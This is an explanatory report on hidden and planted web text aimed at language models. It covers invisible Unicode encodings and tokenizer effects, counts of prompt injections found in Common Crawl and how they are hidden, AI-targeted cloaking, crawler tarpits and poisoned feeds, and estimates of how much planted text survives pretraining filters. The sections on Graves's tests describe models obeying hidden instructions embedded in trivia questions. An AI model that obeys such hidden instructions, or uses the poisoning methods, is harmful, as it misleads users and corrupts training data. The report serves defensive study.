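UTF-8, the usual way of storing web text, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic one, as *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) explains. A zero-width space takes three bytes, and a tag character takes four. The word "hello" therefore takes five bytes in Latin letters, or six if a Cyrillic lookalike replaces one of them.

Someone can also spell the whole word in invisible characters, and Graves tested two ways of doing this. One uses a tag character for each letter, so "hello" takes five characters of four bytes each, or 20 bytes. The other writes each letter as eight binary digits, with one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1, so "hello" takes 40 characters of three bytes each, or 120 bytes.

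A 600-character paragraph would take 2,400 bytes in tag characters and 14,400 in the zero-width code. Both are small to store, but software can easily notice thousands of extra bytes attached to a visible sentence. Someone who controls a whole page can more easily hide ordinary letters with a stylesheet. Invisible characters are more useful to someone who can only post plain text, such as the ordinary web user in Graf and colleagues' threat model. A site may strip HTML from that user's comments without checking for odd characters.

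### What the tokenizer does with them

A tokenizer works on character codes, not shapes, so letters that look the same can produce different tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer, like many later ones, uses byte-pair encoding. It was built by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text, until many common words, including "hello", had become single tokens. If the "e" in "hello" is Cyrillic, the tokenizer can't use that token and produces three instead: "h", the Cyrillic letter and "llo". Words that mix the two alphabets were too rare in the sample for the Cyrillic letter to be merged with its neighbours.

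In an experiment by Creo and colleagues, replacing 10% of the characters changed the tokenization 70% of the time, according to Dilworth's *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026).

Invisible characters can break up words even more thoroughly. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted a variation selector after every character, which split "The" into six tokens, one for each letter and each selector. They proposed this as a way to discourage cheating in online exams, since the question looks normal to a student but reaches a chatbot as fragmented text.

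Many older tokenizers had a fixed vocabulary and replaced anything outside it with a general "unknown" token, so the original letters were lost. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) used this for an attack. They replaced letters with lookalikes in a small share of the training examples and gave those examples the labels an attacker would want. The tokenizer turned the lookalikes into unknown tokens, which the model learned to treat as a trigger. When 3% of the training examples for a toxic-comment detector carried the trigger, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

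The 2021 experiment used an earlier generation of models. The researchers fine-tuned them on labelled examples, which is a much easier setting for an attacker than pretraining. Most recent tokenizers can also fall back on single bytes, so they preserve Cyrillic letters. The signal that the attack relied on has mostly gone, though an unusual run of tokens could still serve as a trigger.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the change in tokens matters to a model. It trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design and mix of data but different tokenizers, then asked them simple questions in altered forms, including some with Cyrillic letters in place of Latin ones. Across all the alterations, models with unconventional tokenizers were much more robust. One such tokenizer, ByT5's, treats each byte as a token. All 14 models struggled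 with decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, many of which NFKC would have converted to plain ones.

Splitting words into pieces does much less harm to a larger model than to a program that looks for exact words. When Zhuo and colleagues fed school mathematics problems to Qwen3-32B one character per token, with no extra characters added, its accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. The accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

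### What the filters miss

Curation relies heavily on such programs. The simplest example is a blocklist, which misses a listed word if there is a zero-width space inside it. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) took hateful tweets and inserted invisible characters into the negative words, either one in the middle of each word or one between every pair of letters. They sent the tweets to 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, without any knowledge of the models behind them. Eleven of the services were vulnerable, eight of them strongly.

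In their best-known example, Google Translate translated an English death threat into the Italian for "I love you". The threat had 16 visible characters, but the input box showed a count of 31. These results describe the services as they were in 2021, and the researchers told all four companies about the problem. A blocklist that compares exact strings still has this weakness unless its makers clean the text first.

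Stopword tests like jusText's miss "the" when it's spelled with a Cyrillic "e", because that spelling isn't on the stopword list. If an attacker disguised every word of a paragraph this way, it would look less like English, and the extractor might discard it.

Language identification should be harder to disturb. A typical classifier uses many short runs of letters from across a document, so a few Cyrillic letters in a long English page would barely change the result. If Cyrillic lookalikes replaced every "a", "e" and "o", most words would contain letter combinations that are rare in any language. The classifier might then give the page a low score for English, and a filter like Dolma 3's could drop it.

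The effect on deduplication depends on the method. Exact deduplication compares fingerprints of whole texts, and one invisible character changes the fingerprint completely. Near-duplicate detection usually compares overlapping sequences of words. A 100-word paragraph contains 96 five-word sequences, and a word in the middle belongs to five of them. If one letter of that word changes, the original and the altered copy share 91 of their 101 distinct sequences, or 90%, and most systems would still treat them as duplicates. Many changes spread through the text would make the copies look unrelated.

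Accidents can cause the same failures. Two sites may publish the same Persian article, one with its non-joiners and one without, and exact deduplication will keep both. Filters can avoid much of this by comparing simplified copies of the text and leaving the originals unchanged. The Unicode Consortium similarly recommends that search software normally ignore joiners when matching text, except in scripts, such as those of India, where they may affect the spelling.

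### Can models read what people can't see?

If invisible characters survive these steps, the model still has to interpret them. Recent tests have separately measured whether models can read visible text with invisible characters mixed in, notice that something is hidden, and decode a hidden message.

Models differ greatly in how well they read noisy text. Zhuo and colleagues found that adding one variation selector after every character lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 94.4% to 88.5%, and adding three lowered it to 70.6%. Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one selector and to 2.2% with three, while Llama models could hardly handle the altered problems. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise raised its score with one selector to 72.8%.

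Visible noise often lowered accuracy more than invisible selectors did. When the researchers put the letter "A" after every character instead of a selector, Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped to 3.2%. The tokenizer had merged many of the added letters with their neighbours, and the unusually large drop disappeared when the researchers forced it to keep every character separate. Selectors rarely merge with letters, which makes them easier for a model to ignore.

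*Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (Hellmeier, 2025) tested whether models notice hidden characters. It used ten methods of adding a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace copied text. Some methods used zero-width characters, and others used lookalike letters or unusual spaces. When asked whether a text contained a watermark, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for all ten methods and for the unmarked original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and the small European model Teuken 7B did much worse. These results may overstate how reliably a model would notice such characters in normal use, because the models were asked specifically about watermarks and only one text was unmarked.

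Decoding the message was much harder. When Hellmeier named the watermarking method and asked for the hidden text, none of the six models recovered all of it. When the prompt also included the program that added the watermark, GPT-5 recovered the full message for five of the ten methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for four, or five if a version without capitals counts. These models had no tool for running code.

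Graves gave models such a tool in some tests, and it made a large difference. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Graves counted how often a model gave only the hidden answer, over 8,308 responses:

| Model | Without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
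| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Most of the prompts behind these averages helped the model. In three of the four conditions, the developer's instructions included a hint that the text contained a hidden message, and in two of those they also explained the code. Without any hint, each model followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time when it lacked the tool, and 0% to 11% of the time when it had the tool. An attacker who can only edit a web page usually can't add hints to the developer's instructions, so the results without hints are the better guide to that threat.

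The type of character mattered too. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters but only 48–68% of those in the zero-width code. GPT-5.2 followed 69–70% in the zero-width code and almost none in tag characters. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently, but the experiment did not test this.

Following an instruction is also a stricter test than reading it, because a model may decode a message and decline to obey. When Graves reworded the instruction to tell the model to ignore everything before it, Claude Opus 4's compliance rate fell from 32.0% to 23.9%, averaged over tests with and without the tool, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. The characters were equally invisible in both versions, so much of the difference probably comes from how each model responds to commands. Newer models have since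 replaced all five and may well be better at decoding.

These experiments tested finished models as they answered questions, so they are better evidence about prompt injection than about pretraining. A model trained on false opening hours written in tag characters would learn to predict a run of tag tokens. It would be unlikely to connect them with a customer's question in ordinary letters unless the training data also showed which letters the tag characters stand for. False hours hidden by a stylesheet don't have this problem, because they reach the model as ordinary English.

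## How much text on the web is hidden from people, and who puts it there?

No one knows how much hidden text is on the web. Closed menus, unopened pop-ups and out-of-season notices like the bakery's all count, so a large share of pages probably contain some. Researchers have counted kinds that are easier to recognise, first search spam and more recently instructions written for AI systems.

### Hidden keywords in search spam

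Website owners hid text from people long before language models existed. Search engines ranked a page partly by how often it contained the words in a query, so some owners filled their pages with repeated keywords. Visitors would have found such pages ridiculous, so the owners had a reason to hide the keywords. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) separates "boosting" techniques, which raise a page's rank, from "hiding" techniques, which only conceal the boosting from visitors and the search companies' own editors.

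The simplest hiding technique was to give text the same colour as the background. Spammers also attached links to transparent images one pixel wide. Others used redirection, in which a search engine indexes one page but a browser that opens it is sent straight to another. In cloaking, servers recognised search engines' crawlers by name or network address and sent them a different page from the one people saw. A few sites did this for honest reasons, sending crawlers a copy without menus and advertisements, which some search engines may have welcomed.

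Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated from three samples taken in 2002 and 2003 that 10–15% of the web's content was spam. Their estimate covers every kind of spam, including link schemes that hide nothing. They had no data on how common each technique was, so they could not estimate how much of the spam used hidden text.

### Counting instructions to AI systems

The largest count so far is of instructions written for AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a named web server, such as www.example.com). They collected known prompt injections from research papers and security reports, then swapped in other verbs, targets and identities to produce 3,963 search phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

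That is about 8 pages per million and one host in 87,000. The two rates describe different things, because the owner of one large site can put a line on thousands of pages by adding it to a template.

Common Crawl misses servers that no other page links to. To find some of these, the researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses directly. This added 3,312 instances, bringing the total to 15,387, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The added instances help describe what people write, but they can't be used to estimate how common such text is, because the researchers retrieved only responses that already matched a search phrase.

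Most of the instructions are copies of one another. The researchers grouped the 15,387 instances into 363 templates, ignoring small differences such as the subject of a requested story, and found that 54 templates cover 95% of the cases. The most common asks for a list of random numbers and appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Others are common only because of a single site. Five of the ten templates found on the most pages came from at most six hosts, and together they account for 4,274 instances, more than a quarter of the collection.

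The count is a lower bound even for hidden instructions. The researchers searched only text, using English phrases, so they would miss instructions that are in other languages, disguised, or inside images. They also did not estimate the total amount of hidden text. Their search phrases would not match a hidden sentence saying that Mill Lane Bakery closes at noon, because it contains no instruction, even if someone had planted it to mislead a model. Hidden text of this kind is more worrying for data poisoning than hidden instructions are, and much harder to count.

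### Mostly site owners, often objecting to crawlers

Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform publishes for others, such as job postings and marketplace listings. Only 1.8%, or 220 instances on 127 pages, came from comments and similar contributions by ordinary users. Graf and colleagues' threat model assumes an attacker who contributes text in this last way. Such attackers are evidently rare so far, at least among people who write recognisable instructions.

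Khodayari and colleagues inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording. Some have more than one purpose, so the rows of this table add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers, nonsense or endless repetition |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | No reuse of personal details or copyrighted text |
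| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale word in the reply, or a visit to a monitored address |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Some unrelated task |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, a citation or a link |
| Extracting data | 13 | 10 | The system's own instructions, or secrets it can see |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two may overlap. The host counts imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts have instructions of both kinds. An owner who asks a crawler to output nonsense may well be trying to protect the site's content.

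Some of these owners may not have written the text themselves. An HTTP header named "X-LLM" appears on 1,017 hosts, and a template that asks for a fixed phrase to be repeated indefinitely appears on 1,018. Because the counts are so close, the header and the template are probably part of the same instruction, which people may have copied from a shared configuration file. If so, about half of the hosts in the collection trace back to one text.

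Promotional text is less common but more varied. Some pages contain requests for positive reviews only, and one host has 541 copies of a notice describing each page as the authoritative source on its subject. On 23 hosts, job candidates or their supporters ask screening software to favour an application. Employers also hide instructions to catch applicants who let an AI system fill in the form.

The instructions are rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than elsewhere, and most common on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job boards, web hosts and shops have higher rates, even among more popular sites. Banks and airlines have fairly low rates, which the researchers attribute to tighter control over their page content.

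### Where the instructions are

About 87% of the 15,387 instances are invisible to visitors, most of them because of where they are in the file. The last column of this table is based on how WET conversion and the three main extractors work.

| Location | Instances | Does it reach the extracted text? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | No |
| HTML elements | 4,608 | Often |
| Structured data, such as JSON | 1,996 | Rarely, for example through trafilatura's fallback |
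| Comments | 675 | No |
| Page metadata | 221 | Not normally |

Just over half of the instances are in HTTP headers, or 45% in the Common Crawl sample alone. Extraction drops headers, so 8 pages per million is an overestimate of the rate at which such instructions enter training data, probably by a factor of two or more.

A header is a poor place for text meant to influence pretraining, but it is still a sensible place for a site owner to address live AI agents, since some of them read the server's whole response. The header names show that the text is meant for AI. The most common is "X-AI", with 6,535 instances, and a few name a particular product or company, such as "X-ChatGPT".

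The 4,608 instances in HTML elements matter most for training data. Khodayari and colleagues tried to open the pages containing them in January 2026. They found 2,703 of the instructions still present but hidden, and 236 visible. In another 1,583 cases the text was no longer on the page, and the remaining pages would not load. Of the instructions still present, 92% were hidden.

The main signs of concealment were:

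- poor contrast between text and background (2,397 instances)
- another element on top of the text (1,860)
- a position outside the visible part of the window (1,802)
- type a pixel high or less (1,358)
- an element a pixel or less in width or height (851)

Including several rarer methods, the study's count came to 8,726 signs of hiding for 2,703 instructions, or about three each. This overlap is reassuring because some signs are weak evidence on their own. Text outside the window, for example, may just be further down the page. Tiny, pale text underneath another element is much harder to explain as careless design.

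Only 281 instances use rules that switch an element off, like the `display:none` on the bakery's December notice. Extractors can recognise these styles most easily, but removing the switched-off elements would still leave most of the concealed instructions in place. The people who hid them may have had extractors in mind, but they could equally have copied old search-spam tricks, which relied on matching the text colour to the background.

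### How long they stay online

Once an owner adds an instruction, it tends to stay. Khodayari and colleagues looked up dated copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from about three months earlier, 93.1% already had the instruction. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months earlier and 65.8% for copies from twelve months earlier. With monthly crawls, an instruction that stays up for a year has roughly a dozen chances of being collected.

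These figures cover the period before October 2025 but leave out every instruction deleted by then. By the January 2026 visits, only a few months later, a third of the instructions in HTML elements had gone. The researchers mention expired listings, changed forms and removed content as likely reasons. Headers probably last longer, because an owner sets one once for the whole server and then forgets about it.

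### Is it increasing?

The main evidence of growth comes from Google's security researchers, who searched several Common Crawl releases for well-known injection phrases. They used the Gemini model to judge whether each hit fitted the rest of its page, then checked the results by hand. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google published no absolute counts, which makes the increase hard to interpret. A 32% increase could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Each release of Common Crawl also contains a different selection of pages, and a single large site with an instruction in its template could produce a jump of this size. An increase is plausible, since more people now use AI agents and there is more to gain by misleading those agents, but two measurements three months apart don't establish a rate of growth.

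"Malicious" here covers only attempts to steal data or destroy files, and much of the rest was harmless. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes a prank that tells AI assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Some site owners asked assistants to include helpful context when summarizing their pages, while others wanted assistants to call their company the best. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

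The malicious attempts were mostly crude. Some tried to make an assistant email credentials to a given address, and others tried to make it delete everything on the user's computer. Google judged that most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and found few signs of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. This is consistent with Khodayari and colleagues, who found 13 attempts at data theft among 15,387 instances and found that models seldom obeyed the instructions.

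*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, gives a more worrying picture. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the report uses the company's own monitoring data. Irrelevant output was again the most common aim, at 28.6% of cases, followed by destroying data at 14.2% and getting past automated content moderation at 9.5%. One page, found in December 2025, advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a real review system.

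The two studies also differ on visibility. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the instructions were in plain view, compared with 236 of the 15,387 (1.5%) in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. Part of the gap must come from headers, which make up half of the academic collection but are not a separate category among Unit 42's main delivery methods. Unit 42 also selected its pages differently, and its report describes malicious websites, whereas the academic study includes thousands of site owners who object to crawlers. The two sets of results can't be combined because Unit 42 gives percentages but no total. The academic figure is the better guide to Common Crawl because the data behind it come from there.

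Visible instructions can be innocent. Unit 42 begins its own article with an italicized note, in which it asks AI agents to treat the article's examples as educational and not to follow them.

Some criminals now combine hidden instructions with search spam. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler found two campaigns whose operators pushed their sites up the search results so that AI agents would be more likely to find them. One site posed as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. Both used page styling to hide instructions for the agents.

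### Pages served only to AI crawlers

All of these counts miss cloaking aimed at AI systems, because an archived copy of a page can't reveal it. Users could notice search-engine cloaking when they clicked on a result and saw the real page, but someone who reads only a chatbot's summary never opens the page.

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested whether sites respond differently depending on the name a visitor's software gives. They started from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains and were able to compare 4,705 distinct sites. They requested each page many times within a minute or two, from the same place and with the same software, changing only the name the software gave. Pages also change as headlines and advertisements rotate, so they made several of the requests under Chrome's name to measure this normal variation. The table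 shows the share of sites that refused each name or sent it a page that differed by more than the normal variation.

| Name given | Refused | Altered page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, extra visit | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
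| CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler | 25.3% | 3.9% |

Sites refuse crawlers far more often than they deceive them. A quarter of popular sites turned away a visitor that called itself CCBot, and such refusals affect what Common Crawl contains much more than deception does. The real CCBot may be refused less often, because the researchers sent its name from a university network, and a site that checks network addresses would have treated their visitor as an impostor. When they asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve pages from sites that had refused a visitor using the fetcher's name, it received 77% of them. They did not run this test with CCBot.

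Most of the pages were altered for ordinary reasons. Many sites send a shorter version to anything that isn't a browser, or a pre-rendered copy to crawlers that don't run scripts. The unknown bot received altered pages from 2.9% of sites, so only about one site in a hundred seems to have changed its content because of CCBot's name.

Chen and colleagues then looked for text that was addressed to AI systems and missing from the version sent to browsers. They found it on four sites. Two sent documentation to coding agents, and one sent a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored text to its pages when a request used any of the AI names tested, including CCBot's. Browsers and Googlebot did not receive this text. A person who asked a chatbot about one of those articles could have been given advertising that the site's human readers would not have seen.

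The study found such text on only four of 4,705 sites, although its method detected 97% of the differences that the researchers planted on test pages. The main weakness is the choice of sites. Recognisable instructions to AI systems are most concentrated on sites ranked below 100,000, and cloaking may be too, but the study mainly reports refusals for less popular sites. It also covers only a single week. The results do suggest that a search of Common Crawl would miss little on popular sites, because 76 of the 77 sites whose pages matched the researchers' list of AI-directed phrases sent the same text to browsers.

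Many sites address AI systems in a file called llms.txt, which anyone can open but few people have reason to. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17% had this file. On about 70 sites, it contains instructions for models to describe the company in a certain way, recommend particular products of the company's, or prefer its pages to other people's.

### Mazes and deliberately bad data

Some site owners serve junk text to unwanted crawlers instead of blocking them. One way to do this is with a crawler tarpit, a program that answers a crawler with an endless supply of generated pages, each linking to more. Anyone who opens one of these pages can read the text, but people have little reason to visit them.

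*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied several of these tools. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, generates text with a Markov chain, a simple statistical model that picks each word based on the words just before it, so the phrases sound normal but the paragraphs make no sense. It also sends each page very slowly to waste the crawler's time. Iocaine, released the same month, sits in front of an existing site and gives suspected crawlers strings of words, titles and links. In a test on the researchers' own computers, a crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests. After 1,500 requests to Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit.

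Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a commercial trap for crawlers. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (March 2025) announced it as an option for all customers, including those on the free plan. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site's rules, it leads the crawler into a set of linked, AI-generated pages. Cloudflare's documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, explains that the entrances are invisible links with a "nofollow" tag, which asks crawlers not to follow them. Crawlers that respect the tag stay out, and Cloudflare can identify any visitor that enters as a bot.

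To avoid spreading falsehoods, Cloudflare fills the labyrinth's pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the site, according to *Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth traps web-scraping bots in a maze of decoy pages*. A model trained on these pages would learn some accurate science that the crawler's owner hadn't planned to collect.

Futurism says Poison Fountain aims to sabotage AI models through their training data and, citing The Register, reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The project runs a feed of generated text and code. Participating site owners add a server rule that forwards requests from AI crawlers to the feed and sends the crawlers its output.

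The output looks much more credible than a tarpit's. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 documents by hand and found at least one false claim, misused programming function or piece of broken logic in 68% of them. One document was a plausible report of a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The feed produces something new for every request, so a corpus builder can't remove its output by searching for known copies.

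Very little of this material has turned up in Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues followed up eight addresses that Reddit users had named as serving such text. The six crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three of these addresses: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. Two websites belonging to Iocaine's developer contributed another 4,353. Google puts a typical crawl at 2–3 billion pages, so the six crawls together would hold at least 12 billion, and these documents would make up less than one in two million. Zhang and colleagues also found one Nepenthes page from 2025 in FineWeb.

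All of the captured documents came from sites run by the tools' own makers. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list had no record in Common Crawl. This search would miss owners who never mention their tarpits on Reddit, so the true number is higher, perhaps much higher. Common Crawl also can't show what the AI companies' private crawlers have collected. Still, people who object to AI crawlers mostly just block them. More than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to do so by July 2025, and data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues found in Reddit communities devoted to arguing about AI.

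### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The text on these sites isn't hidden, but few people seem to read it. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign online interference, exposed the network in February 2024.

This mismatch between effort and audience led some researchers to suspect that the intended readers are machines. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. It noted that the sites were awkward to use and suggested that their purpose might be "LLM grooming", or filling the web with text in the hope that language models would absorb it. The following month NewsGuard, a company that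 rates news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less in a test of four chatbots, where 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. The chatbots tended to refer to these sites when asked about subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were using whatever material was available, and that the main problem was "data voids", subjects with too little reliable material.

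The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard selected claims that the network was known to promote and worded some of its questions to invite a false answer. This is a fair way to look for a weakness, but it exaggerates how often ordinary users would encounter one. The lower figures better reflect normal use, though they come from a small set of questions.

Neither result shows that the network has changed what models learn in training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article most likely found it through a web search. Low success rates also don't show what the network's operators intended. They may well have set out to influence models and succeeded mainly on subjects that hardly anyone else had written about.

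## How likely is planted text to survive crawling and filtering?

For planted text to enter a pretraining corpus, a crawler has to fetch the page, an extractor has to keep the text, and the filters have to accept the document. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of each step for visible comments posted on other people's sites. They did not test hidden text, but several of their figures also apply to it.

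### Earlier attacks that avoided the uncertainty

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two attacks on datasets whose sources an attacker could look up in advance. For the expired-domain attack, they examined ten datasets that listed the web addresses of images. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in any of the ten, including LAION-400M, for $60 a year. Older datasets were more vulnerable, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images had addresses on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

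The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

The Wikipedia attack depends on timing. English Wikipedia takes a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and copying all the articles takes nearly a day. The researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's rate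 limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Strict checking also rejects harmless changes, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

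### HalfLife, step by step

Most of a pretraining corpus comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker can't know which of them will end up in it. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate the odds. It multiplies three probabilities:

```
P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)
```

A page is "injectable" if the attacker can add text to it. The text is "captured" if it appears in the extractor's output, and "not filtered" if the document then passes curation. Each step's probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step.

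To estimate the first term for comments, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found it on 3.4%. For the second term, they replaced real comments in archived pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran Resiliparse, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. For the third, they put the extracted pages through three of Dolma 3's filters, which passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them. About 5.5% of the extracted pages therefore passed all three filters.

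The full calculation from the paper's own figures is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, although its introduction gives 0.15%. The table follows 10,000 crawled pages through each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 340 |
| Resiliparse keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 244 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 70 |
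| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 28 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 13 |

### The filters judge the whole page

The rule-based filters check a page's address, length, symbols, repetition and word length. The English filter keeps a document only if a classifier gives a probability above 65% that it is in English. The document must also contain at least two common English words.

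The quality filter is a classifier that scores how closely a document resembles a set of good examples. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report that introduced Dolma 3, the good examples came from chatbot conversations and a collection of plain-language answers to people's questions, while the bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. Dolma 3 sorts documents into 24 topics, and each topic has its own minimum score.

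Suppose a recipe blog has a page of 960 words, and someone adds a 40-word comment that falsely says Mill Lane Bakery has stopped selling rye bread. The comment makes up 4% of the new total, so it barely changes the page's length, share of symbols or probability of being English. The quality classifier combines evidence from all the words, so the 960 words about cooking outweigh the 40 about the bakery. Unless the page was already close to a cutoff, the filters will treat it as they would have without the comment.

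HalfLife's results are consistent with the idea that the rest of the page largely decides whether planted text survives. With their original comments, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% with planted comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival.

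None of these filters checks whether a statement is true. One test comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it received a quality score about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps in other filters. They ran the poisoned examples from three published attacks through several filters and pipelines, alongside clean versions of the same documents. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. When run on its own, DCLM's quality classifier passed 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, the feed of deliberately flawed documents, but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

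The filters in most other open corpora also work on whole documents. For example, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a rule that removes a document if 12% or fewer of its lines end with punctuation. *FLUX* (2026) criticizes such all-or-nothing decisions because they throw away good passages on messy pages, and its pipeline removes single lines where it can. C4 also has rules for individual lines, and Dolma 3 has some for sentences. These rules can catch a fragment that looks like junk, but not a false statement in a well-formed sentence.

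Deduplication affects planted text differently because it removes repeated text. Dolma 3 first removes exact copies of documents, then near-copies. It then searches the remaining documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that occur more than once, and keeps at least one copy of each. It also removes short pieces of text between repeated passages. If the December notice were in the middle of a long footer on every page of the bakery's site, this step would delete nearly all the copies.

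Dolma 3 keeps only the most recently crawled version among near-copies of a document. If someone adds a sentence to an old page, the altered version may replace the clean one in the corpus. If the site owner removes a planted comment, the cleaned page may likewise replace the altered one, as long as the crawler returns before the corpus's cutoff date.

A planted sentence can also appear more than once in training, because Dolma 3's developers repeat their best documents and leave out the worst. In an example curve in *Olmo 3*, the top 5% of documents appear seven times and the bottom 40% do not appear at all. A comment planted on one of the top pages would be repeated with the page.

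### How far to trust the 0.13%

Graf and colleagues used their estimate of 0.13% to calculate how many pages an attack would need. Their target was 250 poisoned documents, which earlier research had found was enough to create a backdoor. They estimate that this would take about 186,000 pages, with a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

That range counts every page tried, including the 96.6% that have no comment section, which an attacker could recognise and skip. Once a comment is on a page, its estimated chance of reaching the corpus is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take roughly 6,300 published comments. HalfLife's own figures therefore imply that the attack takes less work than the page range suggests.

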